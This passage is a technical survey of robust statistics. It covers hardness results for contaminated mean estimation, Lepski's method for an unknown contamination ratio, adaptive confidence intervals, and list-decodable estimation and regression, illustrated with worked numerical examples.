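In the hard example, the contamination lies along a single unknown direction v. Perpendicular to v, the data are exactly standard normal. Along v, they come from a contaminated version of N(δ,1) whose mean, variance and several further moments match those of N(0,1). Anyone who knew v could easily estimate δ and thus the mean. But a query about a direction far from v gets almost the same answer as it would for standard normal data, and a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The algorithm therefore needs a huge number of queries or extremely precise answers.

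Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart use this example to prove that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can improve on an error of order ε√log(1/ε) if the adversary can both add and delete probability mass. They also give an algorithm with an error of order ε whose running time roughly matches their lower bound. The lower bound depends on deletion, which lets the adversary hide a larger shift while keeping the variance normal. Diakonikolas and Kane report that an efficient algorithm with an error of order ε exists under Huber contamination, which doesn't allow deletion.

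The gap can be much larger in other problems. Suppose only k of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero, and k is much smaller than √d. About k log d samples are enough in principle to estimate the mean to a fixed accuracy, even with a small amount of contamination. A fast algorithm achieves this on clean data, but the known fast algorithms for contaminated data need about k² log d samples, which is a hundred times as many when k = 100. The 2016 lower bounds indicate that statistical query algorithms can't do substantially better in polynomial time.

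These results are strong evidence of hardness, but they don't cover every algorithm. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) extends them to the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of algorithms based on convex optimisation. If the distribution along v matches the first k − 1 moments of N(0,1), these algorithms need about d^(k/2) samples to detect the hidden direction efficiently, although on the order of d samples are enough in principle. With d = 1,000 and k = 4, that means about a million samples instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

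The same paper mentions an exception: if the distribution along v is discrete, a lattice-based algorithm can find v quickly from about d samples, however many moments match. The algorithm fails as soon as a little noise is added, so it doesn't help with realistic data, but it shows that an algorithm outside these classes can beat the lower bounds.

A related approach considers tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data. It relies on the conjecture, described in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024), that a problem is computationally hard if no such test can solve it. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses this approach to derive another gap for robust mean estimation. But *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) reports a problem in robust statistics for which the approach gives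 the wrong prediction.

### Where the algorithms use ε

The filter needs ε to determine when to stop and which points to remove. In the randomised version, ε also sets how many points receive a score. If the user sets ε too high, the filter may stop early, and its guarantee is only the one for that higher value. If the user sets ε too low, the variance may stay above the stopping threshold even after the harmful outliers are gone. The basic filter may then find no valid removal threshold, while the randomised one continues to remove inliers.

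The halving method for normal data doesn't take ε as an input, because neither its weights nor the final median depend on it. The version for bounded fourth moments needs ε, because the share of points it discards depends on ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the filter's user can try a series of values for ε and choose among the results.

### Assumptions that neural networks do not meet

All these theorems assume that we know something about the inliers, such as their distribution or a bound on their moments, and the algorithm compares the data with this assumption. We do not know these properties in advance for the gradients or representations of a neural network, whose spread differs between directions and changes during training.

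Genuine but rare samples can also look like outliers. Suppose 1% of the clean photographs in a dataset show dogs in snow, and their representations lie 10 standard deviations from the others in one direction. They raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2. A filter set for a variance of 1 will tend to remove these photographs. Setting it for a variance of about 2 can keep them, but the guaranteed error is then of order √(2ε), or about 0.45 at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

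The theorems also require many more samples than dimensions. For n clean samples from a d-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is about (1 + √(d/n))². When n = d, this is 4, so clean data look contaminated. If C = 1 in the stopping rule and ε = 0.01, the filter stops only when the largest eigenvalue is below 1.046. Clean data meet this condition only with at least about 2,000 samples per dimension.

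If a network has 25 million parameters and is trained on a million images, each image's gradient has 25 million coordinates, so there are 25 times as many dimensions as samples. Even if the gradients were clean and normal with variance 1 in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of their sample covariance would be about 36.

Representations are much shorter. With 1,000 coordinates and a million images, the same formula gives an eigenvalue of about 1.06, so the sample size is less of an obstacle. But the encoder that computes these representations was trained on the contaminated data, so the outliers can also change the representations of the inliers, whereas even strong contamination leaves the remaining inliers unchanged.

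## Theorems for an unknown contamination ratio

A user who sets the filter's ε too high, to be safe, gets only the weaker guarantee for that value. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to avoid most of this loss by running the estimator with several values of ε and comparing the answers.

### Choosing among guesses

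Call the value that the user enters a guess, β, and let f(β) be the error that the estimator guarantees when the true ε is at most β. This bound grows with β. If β is below ε, the answer may be arbitrarily wrong. The method works as follows:

1. Run the estimator with each guess on a grid, such as 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two guesses β and γ agree if their answers are at most f(β) + f(γ) apart.
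3. Find the smallest guess that agrees with every larger one, and return its answer.

For example, suppose f(β) = β and the four runs give these answers:

| Guess β | Answer | Where the truth lies if ε is at most β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The answer for a contamination ratio of 0.1 differs by 0.07 from the answer for 0.2, where the rule allows 0.3, and by 0.25 from the answer for 0.4, where it allows 0.5. But the answer for 0.05 differs by 0.85 from the answer for 0.1, where the rule allows only 0.15. The method therefore chooses the ratio 0.1 and returns the answer computed for it, which is 0.05.

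To prove this works, let γ be the smallest guess on the grid that is at least ε. The guarantee holds for γ and every larger guess, so the answer for each such guess β is within f(β) of the truth. By the triangle inequality, γ then agrees with every larger guess, so the method chooses either γ or a smaller guess. If it chooses a smaller guess β̂, the guarantee may not hold for β̂, because β̂ is below ε. But β̂ agrees with γ, so their answers are at most f(β̂) + f(γ) ≤ 2f(γ) apart. The answer for γ is within f(γ) of the truth, so the returned answer is within 3f(γ) of the truth.

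A finer grid brings γ closer to ε but requires more runs. Halving the guess each time covers the range from 0.49 to 0.001 in 10 runs, with an error of at most 3f(2ε). Dividing by 1.1 instead takes about 65 runs, with an error of at most 3f(1.1ε). If ε is below the smallest guess, the bound is three times f at that guess.

In one dimension, a simple change reduces the factor from 3 to 2. The changed method finds the smallest guess whose range in the table has a point in common with the ranges of all larger guesses, and returns any point that lies in all of these ranges. In the example, this is any number from −0.05 to 0.15. In many dimensions the ranges are balls, and finding a point that lies in all of them can be slow, whereas the first method needs only the distances between pairs of answers.

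No rule can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose two runs have error bounds of 0.01 and 1 and give the answers 1.01 and 0. If both bounds hold, the truth may be 1, so a rule with factor c has to return a number within 0.01c of 1. If only the second bound holds, the truth may be −1, so the same number also has to be within c of −1. Both conditions can be met only if c is at least 2/1.01, or about 1.98. Shrinking the first bound brings this minimum arbitrarily close to 2.

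Oleg Lepski published this idea in 1991 for signals observed in Gaussian noise, before it was used for outliers. Statisticians call such rules Lepski's method.

The chosen guess is not an estimate of ε. In the example, ε could be 0.3, in which case only the first row of the table would be reliable. The truth could then be 0.70, and the returned answer of 0.05 would be off by 0.65. The answers rule out only values of ε up to 0.05, because no number is close enough to both 0.90 and 0.05.

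### Where the method fails

The proof assumes that ε is below the estimator's breakdown point, since otherwise even the largest guess may give a meaningless answer. It also assumes that the user can compute f, but many theorems give f only up to an unspecified constant. A user who sets this constant too high gets a valid but weaker guarantee. If the constant is too low, good answers may appear inconsistent, and the method may select a guess that is much too large.

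Sometimes f depends on the quantity being estimated. Jain and colleagues discuss a random network in which each pair of nodes has a link with probability p, except that an adversary controls the links of a share ε of the nodes. The error bound for p depends on p itself. They first run the estimator with the largest possible guess to get a rough value of p, use it to compute f, and then apply the method. The additional error is negligible except when p is close to 0 or 1 and ε is very small.

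The method can fail completely when a second quantity is unknown. Suppose the clean data may have any distribution with variance σ². If the user knows ε, trimming a share ε of the samples at each end gives an error of order σ√ε. If the user knows σ instead, repeatedly removing the sample farthest from the mean until the remaining variance is of order σ² gives an error of the same order. Jain and colleagues prove that when both are unknown, no method can guarantee this error for all σ and ε, even with a fixed allowance for additional error.

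Their counterexample is easy to check with an allowance of 1. Suppose 90% of the samples are 0 and 10% are 21. If the clean distribution always gives 0 and the 21s are contamination, σ is 0, so the estimate must be at most 1. If all the samples are clean, ε is 0 and the mean is 2.1, so the estimate must be at least 1.1. No number satisfies both conditions.

Normal data do not have this problem, because the spread of the bulk of a normal distribution determines σ. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the samples from their median, can be rescaled to estimate σ with a relative error of order 1/√n + ε, and computing it does not require knowing ε.

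Neural networks face a more basic obstacle. The user would need to measure the distance between encoders by something other than the distance between their parameters, and no theorem gives f for deep networks. Jain and colleagues leave even regression and gradient descent as open problems.

### Wrong guesses in practice

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested how much a wrong guess reduces accuracy without any such correction. They fixed the true ratio at 0.20 and gave each estimator guesses from 0.01 to 0.46, on four combinations of normal data and contamination. Their filter performed almost equally well at every guess. An estimator that reweights the samples by gradient descent was as accurate with guesses above 0.20 as with the correct one, but less accurate with guesses below it. In two of the four cases,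 the coordinate-wise trimmed mean lost accuracy as the guess increased and ended up less accurate than the ordinary mean.

The filter is stable because Anderson and Phillips had replaced its stopping rule with one that does not use the guess. For n samples in d dimensions, their filter stops when the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at most (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², which is about 6 for n = d = 500. The guess has only a small effect on which points the filter removes.

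They changed the rule because even clean data fail the usual one when n is no larger than d, so the filter keeps removing inliers. In a test with 500 samples in 500 dimensions and 10% outliers, the original filter had an error of 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. The new rule reduced the filter's error to 1.07, nearly the same as that of the mean of the inliers alone.

Both rules assume that the user knows the covariance of the clean data, and this mattered more than ε when Anderson and Phillips tested real representations. They took 1,000 images of cats and dogs and computed representations with 512 to 2,048 coordinates from four pretrained image networks. They then tried to estimate the average cat representation, with the dogs as outliers. The filter failed badly even though they gave it the true share of dogs, and it still failed with 5,000 images and 512 coordinates. The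 best method was a variant that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, which scores each point in many directions instead of only along the top eigenvector. It nearly matched the average of the cats alone. However, Anderson and Phillips used a version of it that stops early, and this version had performed worse on synthetic data when the guess for ε was too low.

The synthetic results are encouraging, but each test used a fixed kind of contamination. An adversary who knows the guess and the stopping rule could do more damage.

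### Error bars

A 95% confidence interval for a mean is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true mean with probability at least 95%. If ε is known, one can take the median and add and subtract its worst-case error, which gives an interval of length of order 1/√n + ε. This doesn't work when ε is unknown, because the worst-case error depends on ε. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) points out that Lepski's method doesn't help here, because it selects a good estimate without measuring that estimate's error.

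Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, determined how short a confidence interval can be if it must be valid for every contamination ratio up to 0.05 and every distribution of outliers. For normal data with variance 1, the optimal length is of order 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε), where n is the number of samples and ε is the true ratio. For a million clean samples, this is roughly 0.27, compared with 0.001 if ε is known to be 0, ignoring constants in both cases. Halving the longer interval requires raising the number of samples to the fourth power, from a million to 10²⁴, while halving the shorter one requires only four million.

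The interval must be this long even for clean data because the user can't rule out contamination. Suppose a million samples look exactly like N(0,1). They may all be clean, or the clean distribution could be N(0.01,1), with 5% outliers that have a mean of −0.19 and otherwise look much like the inliers. To reproduce N(0,1) exactly, the outlier density must be proportional to φ(x) − 0.95φ(x − 0.01), where φ is the density of N(0,1). It is positive up to x = 5.1. Beyond that point there are slightly too many inliers, but only about one sample in seven million lies there.

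With a million samples, nobody can tell these two explanations apart. A valid interval will therefore usually contain 0, 0.01 and, by symmetry, −0.01, so it is at least 0.02 long. The textbook interval for a million clean samples is 0.004 long.

With 5% outliers, a shift of δ can stay hidden at sample values up to about x = 0.05/δ. The largest of n normal samples is typically near √(2 log n), so shifts below about 0.05/√(2 log n) stay hidden. This gives the 1/√log n term. Ruling out a shift of 0.001 would require samples about 51 standard deviations from the mean.

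### Building the interval from the tails

Under Huber contamination, outliers add samples without removing clean ones, so each tail of the data holds at least 95% of the mass it would have in clean data. Suppose 0.27% of the samples lie below −2.78, as they would in clean N(0,1) data. At most 0.27/0.95 = 0.284% of the clean distribution can then lie below −2.78, so its mean must be at least −0.016. Likewise, the right tail gives an upper limit of 0.016. With a million samples, sampling error widens each limit by about 0.01. The same argument at the median gives much wider limits of ±0.066.

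Luo and Gao apply this argument at many points in both tails and keep the tightest limits. Their method needs only the sorted data, and its interval has the optimal length up to a constant. However, the constants in their published formula are loose. For a million clean samples, the formula gives an interval of length about 0.9, while assuming the worst case, ε = 0.05, and using the median gives one of about 0.14.

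When the data contain outliers, the far tails don't help. If 1% of the samples are outliers far to the left, the lowest 0.27% of the data are all outliers, and the limit computed from them is valid but far too low. Only points with more than 1% of the data below them help, and these lie closer to the centre. This produces the term 1/√log(1/ε). Luo and Gao extend the method to any ε up to 0.49 and, by using a union of several intervals, to data that are mostly outliers.

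The tails can reveal a shift only if they fall off quickly enough. The Laplace distribution has a density proportional to exp(−|x|), and shifting it by δ changes the density by at most a factor of exp(δ) at any point. With 5% outliers, an adversary can therefore hide any shift up to log(1/0.95) = 0.051 perfectly, and no amount of data will reveal it. At the other extreme, the average of three uniform random numbers has sharp endpoints, which make a shift much easier to detect. With known ε, the optimal length is of order 1/√n + ε in every row of this table:

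| Clean data | Order of the optimal length, ε unknown | Value for a million clean samples, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three uniform numbers | (1/n + ε)^(1/3) | 0.01 |
| Normal, variance known | 1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε) | 0.27 |
| Normal, variance unknown | Constant | Does not shrink |
| Laplace or Student's t | Constant | Does not shrink |
| Normal, adversary can also delete | Constant | Does not shrink |

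The third row is the most troubling in practice, because one rarely knows the variance exactly. A normal distribution with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.99 has slightly lighter tails than N(0,1). Its density multiplied by 0.95 is below that of N(0,1) everywhere, so adding 5% outliers can reproduce N(0,1) exactly. An uncertainty of 1% in the standard deviation is therefore enough to make a shift of 0.04 undetectable at any sample size. Estimating the standard deviation from the data and plugging it into the formula doesn't solve this. The problem is much easier if the variance is unknown but the user knows ε to within a factor of two, because the length then keeps the same order as with a known variance.

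In the last row, an adversary with ε = 0.05 can turn N(0.125,1) into exactly N(0,1), because the total variation distance between them is just below 0.05.

### Many dimensions

In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended these results to normal data in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. The interval becomes a region, and they measure its size by its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. With ε unknown, the smallest possible diameter is of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε). For a million clean samples in 100 dimensions, the first term is 0.33. If the user knows that ε = 0, the diameter is of order √(d/n), which is 0.01 for the same samples.

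Their optimal region consists of the points that satisfy the one-dimensional limits in every direction. Computing it takes time exponential in d. They also show that statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, cannot easily avoid this difficulty. In the hard case, an adversary again hides the contamination along one unknown direction. By choosing the outliers so that the mixture matches the first m moments of N(0,1) in that direction, the adversary can hide a shift of order 1/√m.

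To guarantee a diameter of order 1/√m, a statistical query algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or answers so precise that simulating them takes about d^m samples, up to a constant in the exponent. Halving the diameter multiplies m by four. No such barrier exists for estimating the mean, even when ε is unknown.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this lower bound:

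1. Estimate the mean with a fast robust method, using a separate part of the data.
2. For a trial share s of outliers, look for weights on the samples, none larger than 1/(n(1 − s)), that make the weighted moments match those of a normal distribution centred at the estimate.
3. Repeat this for a series of values of s, each twice the previous one, and record the smallest s for which such weights exist.
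4. Return a ball around the estimate. The smaller the recorded s, the smaller the ball.

The second step is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The algorithm checks more moments when s is small, up to a limit proportional to m. It matches moments instead of the whole distribution because its estimate is never exactly right, and a limited number of moments can still match when the estimate is slightly off. Even with clean data, a normal distribution centred at a slightly wrong point does not fit inside the true one, no matter what fixed share below 1 we remove, because its tail is too heavy on one side.

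The algorithm uses about d^m samples, its running time is a power of d^m, and the diameter it achieves exceeds the optimum by a term of order 1/√m. For now, the constants are too large for practical use. The proof uses a ball whose radius is 11 divided by the square root of the number of matched moments, so a radius below 1 requires more than 121 moments.

### Counts, shifted means and regression

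The precision lost by not knowing ε also depends on which values the outliers can take. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) studies count data. Suppose each sample is 0 or 1, and p is the probability that a clean sample is 1. If 10% of the samples are ones, p may be 0.1 with no contamination, or 0 with 10% outliers. Any valid confidence interval for p has to contain both values, so its length is at least 0.1 however large n is.

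By contrast, if all the samples are zeros, p must be close to 0, because outliers can't remove clean samples from the data. As long as ε is below one half, the interval from 0 to about 15/n then covers p with at least 95% probability. With 1,000 samples, the interval ends at about 0.015.

If each sample is instead the number of ones in m clean trials, the counts look more like normal data as m grows. For p away from 0 and 1, the optimal length is then the normal rate divided by √m, plus a term of order 1/m. Cho and colleagues also consider a random network in which an adversary controls some of the nodes. The link probability can be estimated about as accurately as in the corresponding count problem, but when ε is unknown, the interval does not shrink even as ε approaches 0. A shorter interval would give a test for communities in networks where earlier theorems show that no test can detect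 them.

*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) restricts the outliers instead. Every sample has the same normal measurement noise, but the outliers have different true values. For example, a laboratory may measure every cell equally well but include a few cells of the wrong type. If the noise variance is known but ε is not, the optimal interval for clean data has a length of order n^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million samples, compared with 0.001 when ε is also known. If the variance is unknown too, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8), or 0.18.

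Their method tests each candidate for the mean by subtracting the corresponding clean part from the data's Fourier transform. It accepts the candidate if the remainder could come from a valid distribution of outliers. The user must decide in advance to trust the measurement noise. Wang and colleagues show that an interval valid for all Huber contamination can't reach this shorter length, even when the outliers follow the two-groups model.

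In regression with oblivious contamination, where the corrupted noise is independent of the inputs, not knowing ε costs nothing beyond a constant factor. Take responses yᵢ = βxᵢ + zᵢ, where the inputs xᵢ have mean 0 and variance 1 and are distributed symmetrically. Xie and colleagues use the sum

S(b) = Σ tanh(bxᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ,

where tanh is a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. At the true coefficient, b = β, each term is the product of xᵢ and a bounded function of the noise zᵢ. Since xᵢ is symmetric and independent of zᵢ, the terms cancel on average, whatever the outliers are. The sum is then of order √n, with a limit that doesn't depend on ε. The interval consists of all b for which S(b) lies within about 2.9√n of zero.

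The clean samples determine the length of this interval. As b moves away from β, they change the sum at a rate of order (1 − ε)n, and the outliers can't reduce this change because every term increases with b. The length is therefore of order 1/((1 − ε)√n), which is the best possible order even when ε is known. For a million samples, half of them corrupted, this is 0.002, ignoring constants. With p inputs instead of one, the theorem requires a sample size of at least order p²/(1 − ε)⁴, and Xie and colleagues don't know whether p has to be squared.

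*Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) reports another case in which not knowing the ratio does not worsen the rate. The task is to estimate a mean when a constant share of the values is missing for reasons that may depend on the values themselves.

### Certifying an answer

Regression is a favourable case because the inputs provide a check that the outliers cannot affect. When estimating a mean under Huber contamination, the user has no such check and so cannot show how accurate a nearly optimal estimate is. For example, the median of a million clean normal samples is typically within about 0.001 of the true mean, but if up to 5% of the samples might be outliers, no valid method can certify an error much below 0.01.

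Information from outside the data can reduce this gap. Luo and Gao calculate how the optimal length depends on the largest ratio that the user considers possible, ε_max. For clean data with variance 1 it is of order

1/√n + ε_max/√log(nε_max² + e),

where e is about 2.72. For a million samples, this gives:

| Largest ε considered possible | Optimal length for clean data, without constants |
|---|---|
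| 0.05 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 |

The first row is far below the earlier figure of 0.27 because the simpler formula treats the factor 0.05 as a constant and omits it. Once ε_max is of order 1/√n, which is 0.001 here, not knowing ε no longer affects the rate.

One could obtain such a limit by checking a random part of the dataset. Finding no outliers among 3,000 randomly chosen samples would show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.001. But this requires a way to recognise outliers, such as tracing where each sample came from. The values alone would not be enough in the example with a mean of 0.01, because about 95% of the outliers lie between −2 and 2, as do about 95% of the inliers.

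## Theorems for data that is mostly outliers

Suppose a sample consists of four well-separated clusters of equal size, and the inlier fraction α is 0.25. Any of the four may be the clean data, so no single estimate of its centre is reliable. But a method can return the centres of all four clusters, one of which will be close to the true centre.

Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this kind of guarantee for clustering in 2008, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extended it to high-dimensional estimation. A problem is list-decodable if an algorithm can return at most L answers, at least one of which has an error below a stated bound. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder may return several possible messages if the signal is very noisy. In most of the theorems below, the adversary sees the inliers before choosing the outliers but can't delete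 any inliers.

Such a guarantee is only useful if the list is short and the error doesn't grow with the dimension d. Returning every data point doesn't achieve this, because in 10,000 dimensions even an inlier is about 100 standard deviations from the mean. Averaging random groups of points would require far too long a list. In 100 dimensions, it takes about 100 inliers to bring the error of an average down to one standard deviation, and with α = 0.25, only about one in 10⁶⁰ random groups of 100 points consists entirely of inliers.

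### How many answers are needed

The example with four clusters shows that the list must have at least 1/α entries. When the inliers are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, about 1/α entries are also enough. The proof uses the fact that the candidates can overlap only a little.

This argument assumes unlimited data. We call a point μ plausible if the density of the data is everywhere at least α times that of a normal distribution centred at μ. The true mean is always plausible. For α = 0.25, we build a list by repeatedly adding any plausible point that is more than 3.3 from every entry so far. When no such point is left, the true mean is within 3.3 of some entry.

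This list can't have five entries. Suppose it did, and assign every point in space to its nearest entry. A sample from the normal distribution around one entry is closer to a given other entry only if it deviates by more than 1.65 toward that entry, which happens with probability below 0.05. There are four other entries, so more than 80% of each distribution lies in its own region. The data contain at least a quarter of each distribution, so each region holds more than 20% of the data. The five regions would then hold more than 100% of the data, which is impossible.

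For smaller α there are more candidates, so a point's chance of landing in any one other region must be below about α, which requires a distance of order √log(1/α). Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) proved this bound in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* by showing that the sets of samples supporting different candidates can share only a few points. The argument using regions comes from Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*.

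The argument needs only one property of the inliers, which is that few of them lie far from the mean in any direction. If we know only that the variance is at most 1, up to 1/u² of the inliers can lie farther than u from the mean, so u must be of order 1/√α to keep this share below α. The 2017 paper proves that the errors in this table are the best possible up to constants, for lists of about 1/α entries:

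| Inliers | Order of the best error | α = 0.25, without constants | α = 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | √log(1/α) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Bounded fourth moments | α^(−1/4) | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | 1/√α | 2 | 10 |

These errors remain even with unlimited data. For bounded variance, a longer list doesn't improve the rate unless its length grows with the dimension.

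### Splitting the data

The construction above takes exponential time. The filter for mostly clean data is fast, but it needs a rough estimate of where the inliers lie along the direction of greatest variance. If the data form four clusters in a row, the median lies between the second and third, and deleting the points farthest from it may delete all the inliers.

The 2017 paper therefore introduced the multi-filter, which can split the data into overlapping parts as well as remove points. At least one part must then have a higher share of inliers than before. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, extended the method from normal inliers to any with bounded variance. For variance at most 1, it works roughly as follows:

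1. Find the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is below a limit of order log²(1/α), return the mean of the data.
2. Find the interval in that direction that leaves out a share α/8 of the data at each end.
3. If the data in and around this interval have a moderate variance, reduce the weight of the points outside it, with the largest reductions for the most distant points.
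4. Otherwise, choose a point s and a margin R. One part consists of all points above s − R, the other of all points below s + R. Continue with each part separately.

Suppose the clusters lie at 0, 100, 200 and 300, each with a standard deviation of 1. A split at s = 150 with R = 20 gives two parts with two clusters each, and the inlier fraction rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in the part that contains the inliers. A second round of splits isolates all four clusters, and the algorithm returns their means.

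The overlap protects the inliers when the split passes close to their mean. If the mean is above s, the upper part loses only inliers that are more than R below the mean, and these are at most a share 1/R² of all inliers. The algorithm makes a split only if each part loses at least a share 48·log₂(2/α)/R² of all the data. For α = 0.25, this minimum is 144 times the largest share of inliers that the upper part can lose.

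Repeated splitting could produce a huge number of parts, so the algorithm also requires that the squared sizes of the two parts add up to at most the squared size of the original. For example, each part can contain 70% of the data, because 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, but not 75%. The squared sizes of all parts therefore never add up to more than n². A part that has kept most of the inliers contains at least on the order of αn points, so there are at most about 1/α² such parts. A final step merges similar answers and shortens the list to on the order of 1/α.

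The stopping rule bounds the error. If the inliers make up a share α of a part and their mean is a distance a from the part's mean, they add at least αa² to the variance, so when the variance is at most V, a is at most √(V/α). With V of order log²(1/α), the error is of order log(1/α)/√α, within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

The method needs on the order of d/α samples, and its running time grows as n²d/α², up to logarithmic factors. Charikar and colleagues' earlier algorithm also runs in polynomial time, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, which is too slow in practice. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) later reduced the running time to almost the best possible.

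These methods can also cluster data that has no outliers. In a mixture of several groups, any group can count as the inliers and the rest as outliers, so the list contains an answer near every group's mean. If the groups are far enough apart, assigning each sample to its nearest answer recovers the groups.

### The cost of using higher moments

For normal inliers, an error of 1/√α is much worse than the best possible √log(1/α), but checking the variance alone isn't enough to detect smaller errors. If 1% of the data lie at distance 10 from the mean in some direction, they add only about 1 to the variance but about 100 to the fourth moment, which is 3 for clean normal data with variance 1.

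The 2017 algorithm therefore looks for polynomials of degree t that vary too much over the data. Its error is of order α^(−1/(2t)), up to factors that depend on t and log(1/α), and its running time is of order (d/α)^t, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For t above 1, the expected variance of a polynomial depends on the unknown mean, so the algorithm either verifies that the variance on the inliers is small enough or finds another way to split the data.

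A statistical query algorithm can't do fundamentally better. For fixed α, the 2017 paper shows that an error of order α^(−1/t) requires either exponentially many queries or query answers so precise that simulating them takes about d^t samples, again up to a constant in the exponent. Chen and colleagues cite a later algorithm that achieves the optimal order √log(1/α) with 1/α candidate answers, using about d^(log(1/α)) samples, also up to a constant in the exponent.

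### Longer lists with smaller errors

An error of one or two standard deviations is often too large to be useful. Most earlier proofs rely on finding a set of samples that contains at least a share α of the inliers, but the mean of such a set can be far from the mean of all the inliers. For example, the rightmost quarter of a standard normal distribution has a mean of 1.27, although the whole distribution has a mean of 0.

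Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate answer. They proved that an error of η is possible with a list of size

L = exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/η²)),

and that no shorter list is enough, apart from the constant in the exponent. This size doesn't depend on the dimension. Before their paper, it was not known whether any list with this property existed.

Their proof refines the argument with regions. Let qᵢ be the share of the normal distribution around candidate i that lies in its own region. The qᵢ add up to at most 1/α, because otherwise the regions would hold more than all the data. When the candidates are close together, each qᵢ is small, so this condition alone no longer limits the number of candidates.

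To limit the number of candidates L, Chen and colleagues compare qᵢ with pᵢ, the probability that a random normal vector points farther in the direction of candidate i than of any other candidate. The pᵢ add up to 1. Apart from a power of α, qᵢ is at least exp(cη√log(1/pᵢ)) times pᵢ, where c is a constant. If every pᵢ is 1/L, the qᵢ add up to at least exp(cη√log L), again apart from a power of α. The sum can't exceed a power of 1/α, so log L is at most of order log²(1/α)/η². A further argument shows that the pᵢ can't be uneven enough to avoid this limit.

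The list has to be very long. Suppose α = 0.25, η = 0.1 and half the data follow a normal distribution centred at 0. Consider a candidate mean at distance 0.2 from the centre. A normal distribution around the candidate, scaled to a quarter of the data, already fits under the density of these data except at points more than 3.57 from the centre in the candidate's direction. Adding about five samples per million there makes the candidate plausible, so the other half of the data can make about 100,000 candidates plausible. If their directions are more than 60 degrees apart, no answer is within 0.1 of two of them, and 100 dimensions are enough to fit that many directions. The list therefore needs about 100,000 entries. For η = 0.01, the same construction in 5,000 dimensions requires more than 10²⁶⁰ entries.

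Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm. It first finds a subspace, with a dimension that doesn't depend on d, that nearly contains the true mean. It then searches a grid in this subspace for points around which some share α of the data has nearly the moments of a normal distribution. Its running time is

d^(C·log²(1/α)/η²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/η²))),

where C is a constant and Õ hides logarithmic factors. For fixed α and η, this is polynomial in d. But for α = 0.25 and η = 0.1, log²(1/α)/η² is 192, so even with C = 1 the first term is d¹⁹². The theorem settles what is possible in principle, but nobody could run this algorithm at such settings.

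### Regression

In list-decodable regression, a share α of the samples satisfies y = xᵀβ plus a little noise, and the adversary chooses both x and y for the rest. The task is to return a short list that contains a vector close to β.

Some distributions of x make this impossible. Suppose each coordinate of x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y is a fair coin toss unrelated to x. Then each of the d rules y = x₁, …, y = x_d holds for a different, overlapping half of the samples. With α = 0.5, any of these rules could be the true one, so the list must grow with the dimension. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) proves that a list of order 1/α is enough if there is no noise and every hyperplane through the origin contains less than a share α of the clean inputs. The example fails this condition because half of the inputs lie on the hyperplane x₁ = x₂,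 where the first two rules agree. Normal inputs meet the condition for every α, because each such hyperplane has probability zero.

Karmalkar and colleagues also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for fixed α, at the same time as Raghavendra and Yau. For normal inputs and a fixed accuracy, it needs on the order of (d/α)^(1/α⁴) samples and (d/α)^(1/α⁸) time, up to constants in the exponents. For α = 0.25, these exponents are 256 and 65,536 before constants.

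Far fewer samples are enough if computing time doesn't matter. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) show that about d/α³ samples suffice for a list of length of order 1/α. With noise of standard deviation σ, the error is of order (σ/α)√log(1/α), which is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But they also prove that a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries, an exponentially long list, or answers so precise that simulating them takes d^(1/√α) samples, up to a constant in the exponent and a factor σ.

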